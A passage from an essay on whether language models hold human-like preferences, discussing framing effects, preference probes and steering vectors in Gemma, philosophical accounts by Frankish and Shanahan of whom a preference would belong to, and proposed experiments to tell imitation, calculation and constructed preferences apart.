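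Gemma therefore seems to have an internal state that works like an evaluation of the options. This is not distinctively human, since a chess program also computes a score for each move, and changing those scores changes how it plays. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than liking, such as being a good answer. These experiments compared different tasks, not two descriptions of the same task, so they don't show whether the evaluation shifts with wording, as a constructed preference would.

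### A model that ignores the frame

It is no safer to infer that a model lacks human-like preferences because it doesn't show a human-like pattern. Some reasoning models hardly react to whether a gamble is about gains or losses. This could mean that they have firmer preferences than people, or that they have no preferences and only calculate.

Suppose a hospital asks a statistician which of two programmes saves more lives on average. She will give the same answer whether the question mentions survivors or deaths. Her answer shows that she can calculate an average, but not how she feels about risk or what she would choose for her own family. A reasoning model may likewise treat a pair of gambles as an exercise with a correct answer. A model with strong preferences and a model with none would then both give the same answer in either frame, so this consistency is poor evidence that a model has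 strong preferences or that it has none.

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that a human opponent can hardly predict a chess computer's moves without treating it as wanting to win a bishop or protect its queen, but that the only underlying desire one needs to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. People play for enjoyment or the thrill of competition, and there is no basis for attributing these motives to the machine. Similarly, if a reasoning model maximises the average payoff, one needs to attribute to it only the aim of solving the problem it was given.

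The absence of other human biases is just as hard to interpret. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. The effect is about 35 points in people, but in the model it never exceeded about 2 points, even when the instructions named the experiment. Bose suggests that the model may lack anything like the pride and anticipated regret behind the human effect, but doesn't think a behavioural experiment can establish this. The text also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model could get the right answer by accepting those statements.

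To learn about a model's preferences, an experimenter needs a choice that calculation can't settle, such as one between a fixed workload for the model and a gamble with the same expected workload. The experimenter also needs instructions that don't ask for the best answer.

### Whose preference would it be?

If a model did form preferences as people do, it would still be unclear whether they belonged to the trained network, the assistant, or a single conversation. The network is a fixed set of parameters that can produce many characters. The assistant is the one developers train it to play, and each conversation has its own history.

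*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the network is a simulator with no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. Only the characters it simulates can appear to have them. On this view, a framing effect would belong to whichever character the model is playing.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this view with the game of twenty questions. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't settle on one unless it writes the object down somewhere. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model might write "I prefer the sure programme" because it suits the conversation so far, without having settled on a preference beforehand. Regenerating the reply many times is a partial check,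 because Shanahan and colleagues expect answers to vary a lot when a model is making something up and little when the answer rests on information in its parameters.

Their paper is about models that have only learned to predict text. They say that later training has unclear effects and may blur the distinction between simulator and character. This qualification matters because developers now put a great deal of training into a single assistant character. If a trait is trained into the parameters and appears in nearly every conversation, it is hard to dismiss as a passing role.

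Frankish attributes even less to these systems. He is willing to say that a chatbot has millions of beliefs, since treating it as a believer helps us predict what it will write. But he allows it only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his account, a chatbot has no needs that would be served by informing or warning anyone, and choosing the sure programme is a move in this game that shows no concern for the 600 people.

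This account doesn't easily explain how models choose their own tasks. When Wang and colleagues let models pick which of two questions to answer, nearly all of them favoured questions on contemplative topics. Answering either question would have been cooperative, so a desire to play the chat game doesn't predict which one they pick. Frankish's rule is to attribute whatever beliefs and desires are needed for prediction, and no more. By that rule, explaining these choices requires attributing something beyond the desire to play the game. He could reply that the models merely believe that one question is the better move. But that belief would predict the same choices as a preference, and when two interpretations predict the same behaviour, Frankish is inclined to treat the difference as one of notation.

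He also asks which entity would have the desire. He rules out the abstract model, such as "GPT-4", because an abstract thing can't cause anything. He assumes the entity is a running copy of the model on a server, but sees a case for the short-lived activity behind a single chat session.

Gilg and colleagues provide some evidence about the division between network and character. They gave Gemma various personas, including an evil one whose preferences ran slightly against the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should have predicted the evil persona's choices about that badly, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with them. The probe also scored the model's activations higher for replies to harmless requests when the model played the assistant, and higher for replies to harmful requests when it played the evil persona. The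 preference vector controlled the choices of all six personas they tried it on.

The overlap is only partial, since a correlation of 0.24 is low and each probe was biased toward the persona it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. Most likely, the personas share some of the network's machinery for evaluating options, but the resulting ranking depends on the character.

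A framing effect could be a property of the character a model plays or of the underlying network. In gpt-oss-120B, describing the model as disagreeable reversed the effect, so there it seems to depend on the character. An effect that kept its direction and size across many different personas would more likely be a property of the network.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful experiments have results that would be much more likely under a human-like process than under imitation or calculation. The easiest way to start is with new items, which should use new stories and also test details of the human effect that a model can't have read about. DeKay and Dou's 81 variants of the disease problem, published in 2024, would work for any model whose training text ends earlier. A model that had only learned the textbook result would probably show a similar gap between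 frames on most variants, whereas people's gaps varied widely. If the model's gaps were larger on the variants where people's were larger, recall of the textbook result could not explain the match, though a habit learned from ordinary writing still could.

Experimenters can also change the conditions that affect the process in people. According to query theory, a frame works partly by changing which reasons come to mind first. Experimenters could ask people and a model to list their reasons before choosing, then check whether the frame changes the order of the reasons and whether that order predicts the choice within each frame. They could also ask for reasons for the gamble first and see whether this weakens the effect of gain wording. On its own, a weaker effect would mean little for a model, because each word it writes depends on the text so far, including the reasons it just listed.

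Requiring a model to give something up to get what it prefers tests whether the preference affects more than what the model says. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. The gaming problem weakens this argument for models, because what a model says and what it does may both come from the same character. For example, a model playing a character who loves philosophy would say so and would also choose to open letters about philosophy.

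Exact amounts are harder to imitate than a general human pattern. An experimenter could attach 10, 20 or 40 temperature conversions to a task the model likes, find the number at which it switches to another task, then offer each task against a third and check whether the switching points agree. No text in the training data gives these numbers, so stable agreement would be hard to explain as the model repeating a human pattern. A lack of agreement would be less informative. Tagliabue and Dung point out that such measures can miss a real preference more easily than they can indicate one that doesn't exist, for example because the model doesn't understand the set-up.

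The most direct test of whether the same evaluation produces different kinds of answer would be to change a model's internal states. An experimenter could take a safer gamble and a long shot, add the preference vector to the activations for the long shot's description, and ask in separate requests which gamble the model prefers and what it would sell each one for. If both answers depend on the same evaluation, the model should choose the long shot more often and also ask more for it. If only the choices change, the prices probably depend on something else, such as the size of the prize. People give the prize more weight when pricing than when choosing, so the most human-like result would be that choices and prices change together while the long shot stays overpriced. The experimenter would also need to ask for unrelated numbers, such as the height of a building, to check whether the vector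 simply makes the model give larger numbers.

The same method could show whether a frame acts through the model's evaluation of the options, as it would in someone who constructs a preference while answering. The experimenter would compare the probe's score for the sure programme under gain and loss wording. If the score falls under loss wording, and restoring it also restores the choice of the sure programme, the frame acts through the evaluation. If the score stays the same but the choice still changes, the model resembles people only in its answers.
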